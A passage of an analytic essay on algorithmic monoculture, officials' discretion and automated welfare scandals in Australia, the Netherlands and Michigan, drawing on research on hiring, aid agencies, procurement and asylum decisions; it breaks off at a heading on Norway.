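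It is harder to say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applications that every firm turned down matched what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed those applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and even independent, competent recruiters would repeatedly reject a weak candidate. The pymetrics data contain no separate measure of ability, so nobody can remove this effect. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the study has no causal evidence.

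*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that two language models may seem to err together only because both fail on hard questions. Once Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also found that if all the models in a sample are alike, a question they all get wrong looks hard, and their shared fault goes unnoticed. The hiring study is therefore strong evidence that one vendor's decisions are correlated, but weaker evidence that its errors are correlated.

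### When the state is the only decider

Someone rejected by one employer can apply to another, but a claimant usually has only one benefits agency. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the 2022 measure is always 1 when there is only one decision-maker, because failing with that decision-maker means failing everywhere. This was already true when officials decided on paper, so software didn't create the state's monopoly.

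Software can remove the variety among decision-makers within a monopoly. When officials decide claims themselves, a claimant who appeals, applies again next year or moves to a town with another office can get a fresh judgment from a different person. If all the officials rely on the same program, the second decision repeats the first. But second chances also help people who don't qualify. If each official wrongly approves 5% of ineligible claims, an ineligible person who tries three independent officials has about a 14% chance of being approved.

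Agencies that rely on the same record are like employers that use the same vendor. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes monoculture as a severe bottleneck, which can shut the same people out of many opportunities. The Dutch income database could be such a bottleneck, since one wrong figure in it can make a person lose several benefits, even though each agency makes its own decision.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem carries over to things the state has to ration, such as public housing or research grants, but not to ordinary benefits. It depends on scarcity, because the second firm suffers when the first has taken the best candidate, whereas paying one pensioner the right amount doesn't reduce what is left for the next. Kleinberg and Raghavan explain their first condition with the example of a single committee that has to hire two people. When the condition holds, the committee does better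 to hire its first choice, meet again the next day and rank the rest afresh than to take the runner-up from the old list. A housing office that fills fifty flats from one imperfect ranking might gain from the same procedure.

### Is an arbitrary decision worse at scale?

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary rejection by an algorithm generally does not wrong the person it affects, though many people feel that it does. Their example is a hiring manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. The method is foolish, but it mostly harms the employer, who will miss good people. If it wronged the applicants, employers would owe them a duty to pursue profit efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. They make exceptions, for instance where an employer has promised to use certain criteria or discriminates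 by race.

When many employers use the same algorithm, an applicant whom it misjudges loses access to a whole area of life. Creel and Hellman think that exclusion on this scale needs a justification whatever its cause. An arbitrary criterion can't justify it, because it doesn't even serve the employers, and a sensible criterion may not be enough if the exclusion is severe. They think the wrong lies in the repeated exclusion, so they propose ways to make it less uniform. Often several models are equally accurate but fail different people. Of ten qualified applicants, one model might wrongly reject only the first and another only the last. An employer could pick one of these models at random for each decision, which would give both applicants a chance with little or no loss of accuracy.

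Their first step doesn't fit a state that governs by law. They wrote about fields where nothing prescribes the criteria, and note that criminal justice is different because courts have a duty to be accurate. A statute that grants a benefit to everyone over 67 also prescribes the criterion, so an official who refuses a 70-year-old because of her shoelaces breaks the law the first time. Their remedy fits even less well, since a lottery would give two pensioners with identical facts different answers. A lottery is easier to defend where the law lets an agency choose among equally deserving applicants, such as those seeking places at a popular school.

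Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture may not exclude more people. If all firms use one ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job however many algorithms the firms use. In their smallest example, three candidates compete for two jobs. If all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether the firms share a ranking or use two independent ones.

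This reply works when the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it fails if each firm hires everyone above a set score, because variety among the algorithms then creates more jobs. They find that assumption implausible for the labour market, but a benefits agency does pay everyone who meets its conditions. When it wrongly refuses a claimant, nobody else receives the benefit instead, and a faulty program can refuse every eligible person in the country. The reply therefore applies better to public housing, where places are limited, than to pensions.

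Even when the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one in a single year doesn't show whether the same people lose out every year. Suppose the same three candidates compete for the same two jobs every year for ten years. A particular candidate's chance of losing every time would be about 1 in 59,000 if the firms ranked the candidates independently each year, and one in three if they kept using one ranking. The average number of years without a job is the same in both cases, but with a single ranking one person has all of them. This is the kind of exclusion that troubles Creel and Hellman.

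Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in monoculture. Discrimination may be easier to find and remove in a single ranking than in results that depend on many rankings and the order in which firms happen to hire. In the example of the misread rule, an auditor has only one rule to check in the single program, but would have to find which fifty of the thousand caseworkers misread it.

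## What do officials with discretion catch, and what does discretion cost?

Officials' discretion is of little use unless they know things the procedure leaves out. When a pensioner's payment drops overnight, the program has only the data that produced the drop, but a caseworker may know that the pensioner has had the same income for ten years and that three of her neighbours rang that morning with the same complaint.

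### What the forms leave out

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of failed state plans, the political scientist James Scott called practical knowledge of this sort "metis". Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, sums it up as "knowledge embedded in local experience". One of Scott's examples is the advice of Squanto, a Native American, to settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. A fixed planting date is too early in a late spring, but the oak leaves also come late that year, so Squanto's advice still works if someone checks the trees.

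Officials lose such knowledge if they aren't allowed to use it. Honig draws here on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who argued that people don't gather information they can't act on. An employee of USAID, then the American aid agency, told him that very few of her colleagues learned much about the world beyond the embassy walls, because they had no way to use what they learned. If a benefits agency keeps its caseworkers but requires them to accept the software's result, after some years they may no longer be able to recognize a wrong one.

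Experienced staff also know which rules to ignore. In a 1964 book on formal organisations, Niklas Luhmann used the term "useful illegality" for rule-breaking that keeps an organisation running and that its managers therefore tolerate. An example is the Veterans Administration doctors who treated outpatients as if the patients were about to be admitted.

Work-to-rule strikes, in which workers do only what the rulebook demands, show how much organisations depend on staff departing from it. Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who protest by obeying every article of the traffic code, which brings the city to a standstill. He also describes workers at the machinery maker Caterpillar who went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing that these were slower than their own. The strikes prove that the written rules are incomplete, though strikers naturally pick the most obstructive reading.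 That doesn't mean each worker needs freedom to choose, since the drivers' shortcuts are common habits that somebody could write down.

A program that applies written rules follows them to the letter every day, as staff do in a work-to-rule protest, unless its designers have built in the shortcuts that staff normally take. The designers may struggle to find these shortcuts, because staff have good reason not to tell head office which rules they break.

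### Judgment at the front desk

Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, describes up close how officials use their judgment. He volunteered for eight months as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency in a large north-eastern US city. The agency helped poor families apply for food stamps, public housing and heating assistance.

On the morning Zacka started, the office had stopped seeing people without appointments because its caseworkers had no time left, and most clients hadn't heard. A man with two screaming children swore at him. Zacka sympathised and also felt an urge to put the man in his place, but he stared at him blankly and said he was just doing his job. In the afternoon, a caseworker whose client hadn't turned up told Zacka to come and see her if he thought someone without an appointment needed one. His instructions didn't explain how to decide who did. He noticed that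 he could hide his new power by repeating that he was just doing his job.

Zacka argues that officials under this kind of pressure, even dedicated and competent ones, drift into indifference, strict enforcement or excessive caregiving. Their agencies expect them to be efficient, fair, respectful and responsive to each person but lack the staff for all of this, so officials narrow their idea of the job until they can cope.

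An official's disposition affects which errors get caught. A caregiver would probably make some calls for the pensioner whose payment has dropped, an enforcer might suspect her of hiding income, and an indifferent official would offer her an appointment in three weeks. Discretion therefore protects her only if the right person is at the desk and has time. Zacka wants managers to keep a mix of dispositions in each office, so that colleagues make one another notice what they would otherwise miss. The mix also makes their checks more independent, because the officials are less likely to all miss the same thing.

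His picture of officials is fairly sympathetic, and he draws it from places where petty corruption is not a pressing problem.

### Aid projects, public works and printing paper

Honig tested whether aid agencies do better when they leave more decisions to field staff. He collected success ratings for more than 9,000 projects carried out by nine donor agencies in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013, and converted them to a six-point scale. He scored each agency's autonomy from 0 to 1, using surveys about how securely it was funded and how willingly it gave up control. He used an index of state fragility to measure how unpredictable each country was.

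All the agencies did worse in unpredictable countries, but the more autonomous ones declined less, as one would expect if discretion helps agencies cope with difficult conditions. Between a country as stable as Armenia and one as fragile as Nigeria, the predicted project rating fell by more than half a point for the least autonomous agency and by about 0.06 points for the most autonomous. Honig could not compare ratings directly across agencies, because one might rate its projects more generously than another, so he did not establish that autonomous agencies do better overall.

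The agencies mostly rated their own projects, which is a weakness, but the result held when Honig accounted for whether project staff, an agency's evaluation unit or outsiders had done the rating. The study covered only nine agencies, so a few unusual ones could affect the result a lot.

Honig also compared two projects from the mid-2000s that tried to improve the finances and management of South African municipalities. USAID, which scored 0.36 for autonomy, sent trainers for a day or less at a time and counted attendees. DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, scored 0.80. It placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on. Staff and municipal officials said that these advisers had changed some practices, while members of USAID's own team doubted that their training had achieved much. Honig adds that the DFID project was not an overwhelming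 success either.

According to IGC's *Choices, choices*, Honig recommends field judgment mainly when a project's goals are hard to measure and its environment is hard to predict. A pension office usually meets neither condition, since anyone can check whether a payment is correct and the rules seldom change without notice. A software failure is an exception, because while it lasts, the office faces a situation its rules did not foresee.

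*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) compared management practices in the Nigerian civil service with independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 projects. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy had higher completion rates, and those that relied more on incentives and monitoring had lower ones. This is only a correlation, and a ministry may monitor its staff closely because its projects are failing.

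An experiment in the Pakistani province of Punjab is better evidence of cause and effect. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with about 600 procurement officers, who buy things like printing paper and cleaning products for government offices. Before an officer can pay a supplier, the Accountant General's office has to approve the paperwork, and it can delay payment by asking for more documents. The researchers randomly assigned officers to get bonuses for good value, more autonomy, both or neither. Officers with more autonomy got 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) to spend without prior approval. For their other purchases, the Accountant General could demand only the documents on a fixed checklist.

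The data covered about 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods. Autonomy cut prices by about 9% without lowering quality. Prices fell 3% with bonuses alone, which could be chance. Autonomy did not affect prices in districts where the Accountant General's office approved purchases promptly, but cut them by up to 20% where the office left many approvals until the last month of the financial year. The researchers had not planned this comparison between districts, so it is weaker evidence than the average effect.

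They explain the pattern with a model of good and bad officials, where a bad official may be either corrupt or lazy. To illustrate it, they use made-up prices for an item that costs 100 at best:

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good monitor lowers the price a bad officer pays by 10. A bad monitor raises it by 15, and raises the price a good officer pays by 35, because suppliers charge more if they expect late payment or a demand for bribes. When half the officers are bad, monitoring lowers the average price only if fewer than one in six monitors is bad.

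The experiment is weaker evidence for discretion over rules than it seems, because the checklist was a written rule that gave buyers more freedom by giving monitors less. Auditors could also still examine the cash purchases after the year ended. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, recommends this combination of more freedom beforehand and a rigorous audit afterwards.

None of these studies involved AI, and all measured projects or prices, so they are indirect evidence about officials who decide whether a person gets a benefit.

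### The same case before two judges

A government buying paper can judge its purchases by the average price, but an asylum applicant gets one decision, and a good average across all applicants doesn't help if that decision is wrong.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examines how much the outcome of an asylum claim in the United States depended on who decided it. The study covers 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, along with appeals. Clerks assign cases at random, so officials in the same office should see similar ones. Yet in the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%, so on similar caseloads they would disagree in at least 83 cases out of 100. In one regional office, some officers approved none of their Chinese applicants while others approved as many as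 68%.

Grant rates also varied with the judge's gender and previous career. The study recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals. It did not recommend quotas, which would make the judges' averages more alike without making any particular decision more accurate.

The differences between immigration judges persisted. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, found that judges' asylum denial rates in the San Francisco court ranged from 1.3% to 91.6% over the six years to September 2024, according to Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*.

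Examiners in the American disability insurance programme all apply the same written criteria, but they have to judge whether an illness prevents someone from working. In 2013 the economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated that for about 23% of applicants the result depended on which examiner got the file. Written criteria evidently don't remove discretion when they call for this kind of judgment.

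Comparing officials' decisions shows where they differ, but a prejudice they all share is harder to find. When Dutch officials gave girls smaller student grants because girls could sew their own clothes, a girl had no written rule to challenge, and comparing officials might have revealed nothing. Programmers can be just as prejudiced, but their formula would have to include the deduction for sewing, where an auditor or a court could find it.

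Discretion also lets officials steal or show favouritism, as the Boston housing clerks did. In Punjab, officers given cash to spend without prior approval could have embezzled it, though the lower prices suggest that few did so on a large scale. Bandiera and colleagues cite cross-country research which found that laws restricting procurement work well in most low-income countries but do harm in richer ones. If so, the value of discretion depends on how honest and competent officials already are.

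### When is discretion worth its price?

Discretion helps people whose cases the rules don't fit, and uniform rules help people whose cases officials would otherwise misjudge or abuse. A simple calculation shows when each matters more.

Suppose a program gets a share m of cases wrong. Officials who can overrule it correct a share d of its wrong results but also spoil a share a of its right ones. The share of cases that end up wrong is then:

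Without discretion: m

With discretion: m(1 − d) + (1 − m)a

Suppose officials correct 60% of wrong results and spoil 5% of right ones. In a normal month the program gets 2% of cases wrong, and officials raise this to 5.7% because right results far outnumber wrong ones. In a month like the one with the heating-grant error, the program gets every case wrong, and officials reduce this to 40%. At these rates, discretion reduces errors overall only if the program is broken more than about 5.8% of the time, or three weeks a year. Discretion would therefore add errors at an agency that repairs its failures within days and reduce them at one that takes months to notice.

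60% is probably too high for officials who spend all day looking at a machine's output. But an agency can reduce the damage officials do by requiring written reasons, or by letting them depart from the program only in the claimant's favour, although the second rule would lead it to pay some people too much.

Exposure excludes officials' own mistakes, so a state could reduce its exposure by giving officials more discretion and still treat more people wrongly in total.

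### Would a neutral official refuse an unlawful order?

Discretion offers little protection against bad instructions if officials consider it their duty to obey them. Bauer (2026) argues in *Resisting illiberalism* that Weber's model of the neutral official makes it nearly impossible to justify resistance to an elected government that is dismantling constitutional democracy. Weber's official may warn the minister but must obey if the minister insists. Bauer explains that Weber had the powerful Prussian bureaucracy in mind and worried that officials would dominate weak politicians.

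As an alternative, Bauer draws on the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's description of civil servants as a "universal class" that mediates between general and particular interests. On this view, ethical judgment is part of an official's job. The dispute predates current worries about illiberal governments. In the 1940s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich wanted officials to rely on their professional standards, while Herman Finer wanted them to follow a strict chain of command from elected politicians.

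Weber's theory gives officials more room to refuse than Bauer's argument suggests. In Weber's account, a superior has authority only within their lawful powers, so an official can refuse a plainly unlawful order by citing the statute. Bauer's argument is stronger when a government has first changed the law, or when each order is lawful and only the pattern is alarming. But officials who are allowed to follow their own ethical judgment can also use it against good laws, as the Boston clerks did when they resisted a lawful order to end racial segregation.

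Officials also need secure jobs to resist pressure. American immigration judges have wide discretion, but the attorney general appoints them and the administration can dismiss them. OPB's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges than it did a year* (2026) reports that the administration fired nearly 100 judges in 2025 and that the number of judges fell by about a quarter in a year. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that judges with high grant rates were among those removed. More than two dozen judges told The New York Times (2026) that they felt constant pressure to order deportations or risk their jobs.

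The judges who remained also had less time for each case. Immigration judges made some 6,000 to 7,000 asylum decisions a month under President Biden and more than 14,000 in June 2026, according to TRAC (2026). They denied 94% of the claims they decided that month, compared with 50% two years earlier (Washington Examiner, *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump*, 2026). With an average that high, few judges can still be as generous as the Miami judge who approved 88% of Colombians' claims.

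Pressure on judges is not the only cause of the fall in asylum grant rates. TRAC found that the rates had been falling steadily since before the change of administration. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on an asylum lawyer's blog, attributes most of the increase in denials to two rule changes for people who arrived at the Mexican border, the first of which dates from the Biden administration. But new rules, like the threat of dismissal, push hundreds of judges in the same direction, so any resulting errors are correlated even though a person decides every case.

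Weber listed protection against arbitrary dismissal among the usual features of public office, and thought its purpose was to let officials do their duties impersonally. Federal judges in the United States have that protection, but immigration judges do not.

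## Did the welfare scandals come from following the rules or from breaking them?

During the 2010s, welfare agencies in Australia, the Netherlands, the US state of Michigan and Norway wrongly accused large numbers of people of owing them money or committing fraud. Critics often cite the first three cases as proof that government by software is dangerous. All four agencies worked under detailed written law. Whether their failures show that rule-bound states are more exposed to AI failures depends on whether the harm came from following that law or breaking it.

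The heating-grant error could have happened in several ways. Parliament might have passed a law that counts the grant as monthly income, in which case the rule would be at fault and the program would be applying it correctly. Or the law might exempt the grant, but a programmer missed the exemption when translating the rule into software. Or the agency's lawyers might have pointed out the exemption, and managers broke the law by counting the grant anyway to save money. The pensioner receives the same reduced payment in each case, but the remedies differ. A caseworker with discretion might soften a bad rule, and careful testing should find a programmer's mistake. If an agency knowingly breaks the law, someone with the power to stop it has to intervene.

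### Australia's Robodebt

Australian unemployment benefit depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran an automated search, publicly known as Robodebt, for people who had under-reported their earnings. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the department took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. This is known as income averaging.

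Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other half. She claims benefit only while out of work, and truthfully reports no income. Tax office records show that she earned A$13,000 that year. Averaging spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each, including the 13 in which she reported nothing. If the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, a person earning A$500 should get A$350. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights and owes A$2,600, when she actually owes nothing.

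Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay hardly varies. But most people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year have just had a change in pay, so the method was least reliable for the group it targeted.

Before 2015, compliance officers investigated these mismatches themselves, handling about 20,000 cases a year, and could require employers to produce payslips. Under Robodebt, the department instead wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference. If they didn't give enough information, it treated the averaged figure as proof of a debt, which it could recover from their future benefits, tax refund or bank account. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people had to find payslips more than five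 years old.

Some staff noticed the problem. Early in 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department that the new process was raising debts that an officer with the payslips would have known were false. Staff who know the old procedure, as she did, are supposed to be a safeguard against a bad system. But she had no authority to stop the scheme, and it ran for almost three more years.

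### What the lawyers had said

The government's own lawyers had objected before the scheme began. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article on the official inquiry, traces the idea to an internal minute of June 2014, which did not identify the existing legislation as an obstacle. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the statutory formula, which required a person's actual earnings in each fortnight. A policy adviser warned at the same time that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

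In February 2015, officials briefed ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that mentioned no legal risk and stated that legislation was not required. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the officials had got round the problem by not mentioning averaging and by falsely claiming that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The cabinet approved the plan, which made up most of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

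The lawyers' later advice was no better than the cabinet proposal. Self-Employed Australia published extracts from the inquiry's report that describe internal legal advice. The advice assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income. The department could use that assumption to justify a penalty on top of the debt. The inquiry called the assumption extraordinary because averaging by itself could not prove the debt, let alone wrongdoing.

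The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard disputes over benefits, rejected averaging as proof of a debt in numerous cases. The department accepted each defeat and kept using averaging, rather than appealing to a court that could have settled the question for everyone. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for Deanna Amato's debt only in November 2019, after she had taken her case to the Federal Court.

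By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money. The Federal Court distinguishes between those who turned out to owe less than the department had taken and those who owed at least as much. The government had demanded money without evidence even from the second group.

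The first class action ended in 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the government agreed to pay A$112 million in interest and accepted a declaration that some of its decisions were invalid. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two claimants used them to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared, which would amount to the civil wrong of misfeasance in public office. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. The money also covers people with a recognised psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt contributed to that death. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026)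 puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the promised savings.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether particular officials had committed misfeasance. But Justice Beach, who approved the settlement, described the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration" and thought it must have been clear by 2017 that it was unlawful.

Robodebt is weak evidence that legal-rational governance is dangerous, since the written rule was precise and fair, and the harm came from abandoning it. It is better evidence that codified procedures are easy to automate only if the facts they require are already in a database. The law called for fortnightly earnings figures, but the tax office's data covered longer periods, so the department automated a different rule that fitted the data. An officer applying the real rule had to ask employers for the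 missing figures, which was slow, so someone who wanted to automate the work had a strong reason to drop that step.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005, Dutch parents have been able to claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The benefits department of the tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' own estimate of their income. Parents pay a share of the bill, and the poorest parents receive the largest allowances. After the year ends, the department calculates what each family should have received and reclaims any excess.

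For about a decade, the department demanded whole years of allowance back from parents who had made small mistakes or none. A legal rule determined how much a parent had to repay. The department separately used an algorithm, which many accounts blame, to choose whom to check.

The algorithm came into wider use in 2013, after newspapers reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and health allowances with false addresses. It scored applications for risk using several dozen indicators and was trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications. Staff manually checked the applications it selected and could ask for more documents. *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented injustice"), a report by a committee of the Dutch lower house, cites the data protection authority's finding that using applicants' nationality as an indicator was discriminatory and unlawful from at least March 2016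 to October 2018.

Under the "all or nothing" repayment rule, parents who could not prove that they had paid the whole childcare bill lost the allowance for the entire year. A missing signature on a contract could have the same effect.

According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Notitie n.a.v. uitspraak Raad van State over kinderopvangtoeslag* (2019), the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, ruled in early 2018 that a family had no right to any allowance because it had left €190 of a €17,062 bill (1.1%) unpaid. The court did forgive what it called rounding differences, such as €48 on a bill of €5,800. Leaving €190 unpaid rather than €48 could therefore mean that a family owed a full year's allowance rather than nothing.

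A decree from the end of 2019 shows how much the rule affected what parents had to repay. In an example in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), the childcare bill is €10,000 and the parent receives €9,000 in advance, but pays the provider only €9,500. Under the new method, the allowance is 90% of what the parent paid, or €8,550, so the parent repays €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent would have had to repay €9,000, twenty times as much.

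### How the rule became so harsh

When the Dutch government drafted the law on income-related allowances in 2004, the Council of State, which also advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would have let the department depart from the standard rules in unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the department had so many allowances to pay out that it would need to work like a machine, and that exceptions would be sand in the gears. Weber had compared bureaucracy to a machine to describe it, while the cabinet used the same comparison to justify removing officials' freedom to make exceptions. Parliament considered adding the clause but passed the law without it.

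Even so, the law did not require an all-or-nothing approach. Article 26 was an ordinary provision that required parents to repay in full any excess they had received. The harsh step came earlier, when the department calculated a parent's entitlement. It held that a parent who had paid 99% of the bill was entitled to nothing, so the whole allowance counted as excess and had to be repaid under Article 26.

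The department chose this reading. In 2009 it asked the state's lawyer whether it could cut the allowance to zero when parents had not paid their own share. He answered that it could set a lower allowance, should assess each case individually and had room to reduce the allowance proportionally. He also thought the strict approach was arguable. The department, which regarded these parents as fraudsters, took the strict approach and defended it in court, and the Council of State upheld it. The department then extended the approach to administrative errors, which the court also accepted.

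Once the court had ruled, officials could say they had no choice. In the case of the childcare agency Appelbloesem, Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, at first wanted parents to repay only the share they had not paid. Then, on 19 December 2012, the Council of State allowed demands for full repayment, and Weekers gave way after his officials told him the law left no alternative. In late 2014 tax authority officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid share, but the social affairs ministry did not want to change the policy.

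The department's arguments were typical of a rule-bound agency. In a 2016 case, it told the court that it could not let parents off if they had paid, say, 95% of the bill. It argued that the legislation allowed no such threshold, and that any percentage would be arbitrary and might tempt parents to pay only that much. These are reasonable objections to a threshold, but the department maintained that the law also ruled out a proportional reduction, which needs no threshold.

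In another case, a mother had paid €11,775.56 of the €11,891 she owed. At a hearing in October 2018, the state's lawyer offered to have the department recheck her bank statements. The department found a gap of €115 and still refused her the whole year's allowance. The Council of State ruled in her favour in April 2019, finding the difference too small to count against her. Even then, the finance ministry warned in its memo that treating small debts more leniently could lead to a sliding scale and unequal treatment.

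On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned its earlier case law. It now read the same statute as permitting a partial allowance for a partly paid bill, and told the department to weigh the parents' interests. The judges explained that the many cases over the years had shown them how severe the financial consequences were (ruling annotated in Drahmann and Jongkind, 2020). Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions, so the judges could have reached this reading years earlier. The hundreds of earlier judgments show that repeated review gives little protection when every reviewer starts from the same precedent.

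The two parliamentary inquiries stress different parts of this history. The 2020 committee blamed all three branches of government and concluded that the all-or-nothing approach did not necessarily follow from the law. The second inquiry examined why the scandal could happen and reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in 2024. Presenting the report, its chair, van Nispen (2024), put more weight on the politicians, who had passed a law for a mass process without a hardship clause, made parents bear the financial risk of wrong estimates, and left Article 26 unclear. Both inquiries mainly blamed the rule and the way officials and judges read it, and the legislature and courts did not need software to make these mistakes.

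### What the algorithm and the officials added

Without the risk model, the department would have checked different parents, and probably fewer of foreign origin. Any parent who failed a check would still have lost a year's allowance. Without the all-or-nothing rule, a discriminatory model would still have caused the parents it selected worry, lost time and delayed payments, but their repayments would usually have been closer to €450 than to €9,000. The damage came from the combination of the model and the rule.

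Much of the selection didn't involve the model. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to pursue childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud. When the team investigated an agency, the department could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it before looking at any of them individually. Senior officials called this an 80/20 approach, in which they assumed that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were innocent, though they had no figures to support the ratio. In the best-known case, the department treated 232 families this way although investigators had concluded that the agency had not committed fraud.

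Officials also had to judge whether parents had acted with intent or gross negligence. If they thought so, the parent could not get a repayment plan adjusted to their income and had to repay the whole debt in 24 equal monthly instalments. If the parent fell behind, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. Between 2012 and 2019, officials applied this label to 25,000 to 35,000 people. The government later examined a sample and judged the label unjustified by current standards in 94% of cases, because the reasons were missing, weak or not properly explained to the parent. Often no second official had looked at the decision.

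The department also had a financial reason to be strict. It received €25 million a year for extra checks, on condition that it recovered that sum by paying out fewer undeserved allowances. Its managers worked towards this target until 2019.

The Dutch case counts both for and against the claim. The cabinet reduced officials' discretion to make the system efficient, and parents suffered as a result. But officials could still judge intent and decide whom to believe, and they mostly used that discretion against the parents. A hardship clause would have helped only if the same officials had been willing to apply it.

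After the 2020 report, the Dutch government resigned and promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. By early 2025 it had recognised about 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 parents who had applied, and many of them were still waiting for an assessment of their further losses. In 2023 the Raad van State (Council of State) gave advice on a bill that would extend compensation to ex-partners and the relatives of victims who had died. It noted that the government had again chosen a broad and generous design, which would make the scheme more unbalanced. A flat minimum is quick to pay, but this part of the remedy ignores individual circumstances, as the original rule did, because it gives the same amount to a parent who lost €1,000 and one who lost €20,000.

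### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched to a new computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Until August 2015, MiDAS flagged suspicious claims and also decided by itself whether people had committed fraud.

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what employers reported. Employers reported pay by quarter, and the system could spread it evenly over the weeks, which produced false mismatches, as in Robodebt. It then put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. Many people had found work by then and no longer checked their accounts. If someone did not reply within ten days, or chose an answer the system treated as suspicious, MiDAS recorded fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits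 back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Someone wrongly accused of fraud over $2,000 in benefits could therefore receive a bill for $10,000 before interest.

Michigan's law reserved the fraud penalty for people who knowingly gave false information. An official applying it would have to consider what a claimant knew, for instance whether the form was confusing or the employer had made a mistake. The software could not do that, so its designers substituted facts it could record, such as a missed deadline. The main fault therefore lay in translating the law into software, when somebody chose to let silence count as proof of intent. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that claimants could sue the officials responsible, because people have a constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the state takes their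 property. So Michigan's agency also ignored the law, though no document like the Australian legal advice shows that its managers knew this from the start.

The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the system had made alone were wrong. Of the 22,589 findings made with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, after Michigan's highest court ruled that the victims could claim damages under the state constitution.

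MiDAS fits the argument against rule-bound automation better than the other three cases. One misconceived instruction applied to every claimant in the state, and no caseworker saw the file before the penalty went out. But the danger arose because the agency automated a legal test that required judgment and was not fully codified. If the law had defined fraud by a list of simple facts, the software would have followed it more accurately, although the law might have been harsher.

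### Norway's misreading of European law

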